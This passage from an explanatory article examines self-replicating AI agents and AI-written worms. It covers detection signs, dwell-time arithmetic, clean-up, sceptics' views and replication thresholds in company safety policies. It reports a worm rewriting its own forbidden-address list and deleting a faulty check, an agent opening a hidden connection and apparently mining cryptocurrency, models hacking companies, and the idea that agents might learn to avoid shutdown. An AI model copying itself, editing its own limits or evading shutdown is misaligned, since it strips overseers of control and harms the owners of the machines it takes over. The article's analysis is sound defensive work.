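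| Computing power | The person can rent machines and pass identity checks | The agent has to rent or break into machines itself |
| Who answers for the damage | The person, if investigators can find them | Possibly the developer or operator |

A worm released by a person is the more immediate danger. Air and colleagues point out that criminals and state-linked groups already use self-spreading malware, and that every model that completed their test is publicly available. The threat of prison may deter some of these people, but it doesn't remove copies that are already running. A jury convicted Robert Morris only after his worm had done its damage.

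Someone who releases a worm may also lose control of it. According to Help Net Security, the Toronto worm found a list of forbidden internet addresses in its own code and rewrote the list without being asked. When a faulty check made copies crash on some machines, it removed the check and tried again. Limits written into an agent's code therefore offer little protection if the agent can edit them.

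The evidence about agents acting on their own mostly concerns unauthorised behaviour other than self-copying. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue Are Becoming Increasingly Common* (2026) describes an agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and the team saw signs that it was mining cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either. This account is second-hand, and neither act is self-copying, but an agent trying to spread could use both the connection and the money.

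In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that OpenAI had found another case of its models hacking companies. Air and colleagues predict, on theoretical grounds, that training might teach agents to avoid shutdown. Companies train agents to pursue long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish one if nobody shuts it down.

Punishment can't deter an agent, and existing law may not settle who is liable for the damage it causes. But a company that runs an agent on its own servers can monitor it and stop it before it copies itself to other machines, a chance defenders don't have with a worm that a criminal builds in private.

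### Signs of a copying agent

A self-copying agent has to do several things that defenders can see. It scans for other machines, moves a very large file, starts a program to run the model, and then uses the chips heavily. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Goldman (2026) in a *Fortune* article on the Toronto worm, considers the file's size an advantage for defenders because moving it creates unusual network traffic.

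A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out on an ordinary office server, but the machines that can run a model are often used for AI work, where such transfers are routine. The agents in the break-in experiment also moved the weights with several different tools and set up each copy differently, so a rule that matches one exact pattern would miss many of the copies.

An unusual combination of signs can be good evidence that an agent is copying itself, even though no single sign is. Suppose a cloud company sees 1,000 legitimate model transfers in a day, and an agent copies itself to five more machines. If every large transfer triggers an alert, only about one alert in 200 is real. But suppose all five copies start scanning other computers soon afterwards, and only 1 in 200 of the machines that received legitimate transfers does the same. An alert that requires both signs would then produce about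 five false alarms along with the five real alerts, few enough for a security team to investigate easily.

O'Reilly expects the advantage defenders get from large files to shrink as models get smaller. On a connection of one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes take about 16 minutes to transfer. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes about seven minutes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes less than two, though compression may make the model somewhat less capable. Copies that contain only a harness are smaller still, but they must keep sending requests to a model elsewhere, and those requests also leave evidence.

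### Two weeks to detect, an hour to copy

The ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, and detection has slowed since then. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median intrusion the company investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

A copy that needs an hour per attempt could make 336 attempts in 14 days. With enough targets, it would need a success rate of only about 0.3% to make more than one new copy on average in that time. At an 81% success rate, defenders would have little more than an hour to remove each copy.

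This comparison probably exaggerates how long a spreading agent would last. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to spies and to North Koreans working in IT jobs for foreign companies. Both try to stay hidden, and the median for each was 122 days. An agent that constantly scans and attacks other machines is much easier to notice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made thousands of failed attempts, and the company shut them out within days.

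In other ways the figure is too optimistic. It measures the time until someone notices an intrusion, and removing the intruder takes longer. It is also a median, while R depends on the average, which a few neglected machines can raise a lot. One type of malware, found on equipment that standard security software doesn't cover, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Such equipment usually couldn't run a model, but it might host a copy of the agent that uses a model running elsewhere.

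In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, often through a ransom demand. In another 34%, an outside party told the victim. In the remaining 52%, up from 43% a year earlier, the victim found the evidence. A self-copying agent has no need to announce itself, so the victim's own monitoring would matter more.

To catch self-copying agents within an hour, defenders would need automatic responses, such as cutting a machine off from the network as soon as it shows several suspicious signs. Defenders already need faster responses to human attackers. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025. But an automatic response to a false alarm can shut down a working business system, so companies may be reluctant to automate responses until alerts become more accurate.

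### Removing the copies

The best way to stop a group of copies depends on what they share. If they all send requests to a company's model, the company can block them. If many lightweight copies rely on a few machines with powerful chips, as the Toronto worm was designed to do, defenders can disable the whole group by finding those machines first. A website that hosts the model's weights could refuse to send them to infected machines, although copies could still get the weights from each other.

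None of these defenses work if each copy carries its own model and harness. Air and colleagues warn that defenders then have to find and remove every copy. The machines running the copies may belong to thousands of owners in different countries.

A single large clean-up may achieve little if it leaves the weaknesses in place. After defenders remove 99% of copies, the population has to double between six and seven times to recover. An agent that succeeds in 81% of hourly attempts could recover in about eight hours if it had enough targets. At the Toronto worm's average pace over its week-long runs, recovery would take more than ten days. For a clean-up to last, owners have to fix the weakness that let the agent in. They may not be able to identify it, because Mandiant reports that companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days. If an intrusion lasted a year, those logs would no longer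 cover the original break-in.

### The sceptics' case

Several security experts saw no reason for panic after the Toronto study. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept" because the test network was so easy to attack. He thinks basic monitoring could have flagged the worm's scanning and repeated attacks, and that the study doesn't show it would work reliably against a network with even minimal defences. O'Reilly also thinks monitoring and login controls could change the outcome dramatically, but he considers AI-driven spread a real and growing capability.

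Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, adds that vulnerable machines have always been exposed to malware. The usual precautions still help, including prompt patching, strong passwords, and two-factor authentication. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology disagrees about patching, because a worm that can reason will look for another flaw when someone fixes the first. Patching one flaw won't stop such a worm everywhere, but every machine without a usable flaw is one fewer target, which lowers R.

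Guan and colleagues reply that the worm was slow and clumsy because of the model it used. They regard its faulty code as a limit of current models that run on one chip, and they expect later worms to be better at avoiding detection. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was a bigger development than Anthropic's Mythos model because the worm needed only a generic open-weight model.

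The sceptics are right about what the experiment showed, and their objections apply equally to the break-in experiment. The reply to them is a forecast, but a reasonable one given how quickly success rates have risen on easy targets. Success rates may not rise as quickly on defended networks, because defenders can use better models too. A useful next test would be to run the same worm on a segmented network with ordinary security software and a team removing copies. If R stayed above 1 there, the sceptics' main argument would fail.

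### Replication in company safety policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", defined as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. The tasks would be simpler than full replication, so the safeguards would start before a model could spread in the real world. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule.

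Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that didn't require any test of copying. A model would reach it by being able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The company would then run more tests and reconsider its thresholds, and it aimed to have stronger security at least nearly ready by that point.

Air and colleagues say replication was dropped from the thresholds in 2026, but the 2024 policy already had thresholds only for weapons and AI research. The checkpoint was also gone by 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for replication.

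Anthropic explained the 2024 change by saying that it had wanted some limit in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered didn't require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave general reasons for the 2026 rewrite, writing that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments and competitors.

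A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 announcement, objected that the company had replaced replication with a much more dangerous trigger, the ability to do AI research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also criticised the new policy for protecting weights against theft while no longer addressing a model that copies out its own weights. Both criticisms are fair, especially since Anthropic published its conclusion about replication without the evidence. The change may have had little practical effect at first. Anthropic's newest model succeeded in only 6% of break-in runs when the company introduced the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons.

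Another complaint in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that the 2026 rewrite made unconditional commitments conditional on what other companies do. If so, restoring a replication threshold would achieve less than it would have in 2023.

In 2025, OpenAI made replication a research category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), only capabilities in tracked categories can delay a release. A tracked capability must have a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it did not track replication because its account of how replication would cause such harm was not yet mature enough. It continues to study the capability and may track it later.

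Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that a company must also prepare for dangers it can't describe in detail, particularly autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, welcomes the research categories. OpenAI has a reasonable case that copying alone does little harm and that the damage depends on what the copies can do. But a copy on someone else's machine is beyond the company's filters and monitoring, so replication can defeat the safeguards OpenAI relies on for its tracked categories. A population of copies that no one can shut down also seems likely to qualify as harm that is impossible to remedy.

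The change matters less for agents that spread by hacking. OpenAI's definition of replication excludes cases that use a tracked capability, such as cybersecurity. At the highest cybersecurity level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some experts thought the models involved might have crossed such a threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the highest level.

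OpenAI's published rules also include loss of control again, this time as a risk to assess under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. But even a strict replication threshold would restrain only the company that adopted it. The models that copied their own weights in the break-in experiment were all versions of Qwen, which neither company's policy covers.
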